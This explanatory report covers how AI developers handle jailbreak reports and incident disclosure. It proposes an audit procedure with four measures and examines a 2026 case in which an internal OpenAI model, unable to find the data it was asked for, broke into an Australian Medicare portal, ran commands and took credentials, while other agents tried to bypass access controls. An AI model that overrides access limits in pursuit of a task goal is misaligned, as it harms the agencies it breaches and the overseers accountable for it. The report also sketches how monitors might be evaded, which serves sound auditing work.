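Developers have long paid for reports of ordinary security flaws, but often not for jailbreaks. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks when it opened its bug bounty in 2023. Google excluded them from the AI bounty it launched in October 2025, and asked people to report harmful content through the product instead. Anthropic pays for them. A person who finds a flaw may therefore need to find out which company accepts reports of it, and under which category. According to Slashdot, the DEF CON researchers wanted a common system modelled on Common Vulnerabilities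 and Exposures, the catalogue that has given software flaws standard names since 1999.

Channels in the other direction, from a developer to the people its models have harmed, are newer and less settled. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI has a criterion for deciding which incidents to disclose, and that it did not confirm its part in the Hugging Face breach until five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Anthropic had not publicly named the organisations its models broke into, though it may have told them privately.

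### An audit procedure with four measures

An auditor could check remediation in five steps:

1. Build a complete list of flaws. The auditor compares the developer's tracker with its support inbox, its bounty programme, its monitoring alerts and the jailbreaks people have posted online. A report that reached the inbox but not the tracker is itself a finding.
2. Send some reports through the public channel from an ordinary account. A senior manager should know about this, but the staff who handle reports should not.
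3. Take every severe flaw and a random sample of the rest, and reconstruct what happened from original emails and release logs.
4. Re-test the fixes.
5. Publish the results by severity, including how long the oldest unfixed flaws have been open.

The table defines four measures for the last step. Each is easy to distort, so the auditor should settle the definitions before seeing the data.

| Measure | How to count it | What would distort it |
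|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | From the arrival of a report until a person replies with an assessment | Counting automatic replies |
| Time to fix | From the report, or the developer's own discovery, until the fix reaches every version in use | Leaving out flaws that are still open |
| Share of fixes that survive re-testing | Fixes that withstand new variants, divided by all fixes tested | Replaying only the original prompts |
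| Time to notify those affected | From the first good evidence that somebody is affected until that person or organisation confirms receipt | Starting the clock when the investigation ends, or stopping it when the message leaves |

Suppose the invented developer has marked 30 of its 40 flaws as fixed, with a median time of six days. That median leaves out the ten unfixed flaws, which are probably the hardest to fix. When the auditor replays the original prompts, 28 of the 30 fixes hold, or 93%. When it tries new variants of those prompts, only 18 hold, or 60%. The developer could truthfully advertise a six-day median and a 93% success rate, although only 18 of its 40 known flaws have a fix that withstood the auditor's variants.

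A developer that hides its reporting form and has a hostile legal policy could score very well on these measures because it receives few reports. The auditor should therefore publish the number of reports too.

### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. The model was experimental, for internal use only, and lacked some of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model had trouble finding the figures, then got into the non-public part of the service, ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI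 found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

Documents released in parliament show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates in Australian time:

- **19 June:** The model breaks into the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a review of billions of past runs that followed the Hugging Face breach.
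- **10 September:** At 2.42 am, OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's security team finds the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The team confirms that the website has a vulnerability.

The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October it admitted to Australian lawmakers that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

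| Measure | Result in the Medicare case |
|---|---|
| Time for OpenAI to discover the breach | Up to 54 days |
| Time to notify those affected | At least 29 days until the email, and another day and a half until somebody read it |
| Time to acknowledge | Doesn't apply in the usual sense, since OpenAI sent the report instead of receiving it |
| Time to fix | Unclear; OpenAI has described its new controls, but the dates above don't show when each one began |
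| Share of fixes that survive re-testing | Unknown |

The 29-day delay is the hardest to defend. OpenAI said it wanted to investigate first so that it could give a full account, which would be a fair reason to wait a day or two. Meanwhile, the vulnerability remained on a government website, where a criminal might also have found it. Waiting didn't make the account accurate either. OpenAI's first email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. For comparison, the EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the AI Office.

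Three other agencies waited to be told. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that OpenAI told Victoria's health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI thought the institute's case did not meet its disclosure criterion because the model's activity "seemed consistent with public access". But OpenAI's agents had also tried and failed to get round the institute's access controls. An auditor should question a criterion that ignores failed attempts to bypass access controls, since a later attempt may succeed.

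Even full compliance with ALC_FLR.3 might not have helped Services Australia, because that component requires a developer to alert registered users of its product, and the agency was not one. An AI version of the requirement should cover anyone a model may have harmed, and should require the developer to keep trying to alert them until somebody confirms receipt. It should also cover internal models, because OpenAI never meant to release the model involved in this case.

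A process auditor could have caught the delay while it was happening. In late August, OpenAI's records would have included an entry for a breach of a government website, with no date for notifying the government. Someone testing OpenAI's public models from outside could not have seen that entry.

An auditor would also need to run tests to check the repair. OpenAI says that it has blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives models stored copies of web pages instead. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. The auditor could replay the records of the June breach through the monitor, then try variants, such as a slower attack or one spread across several agents. It could also build an imitation of the Medicare portal on an isolated network, give a similar model access to it and the same question about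 skin medicines, and time how long a person takes to respond to the alarm. It should also look for ways around the block on internet access, because agents in the health institute case had fetched data through other companies' browsing and download services.

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the incident and found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also found that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks better than a novel incident like this one. OpenAI has promised a taskforce of outside local experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of 2026. In much of the world, each developer now decides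 for itself how quickly to notify, so a legal deadline would give auditors a firm standard to check against.
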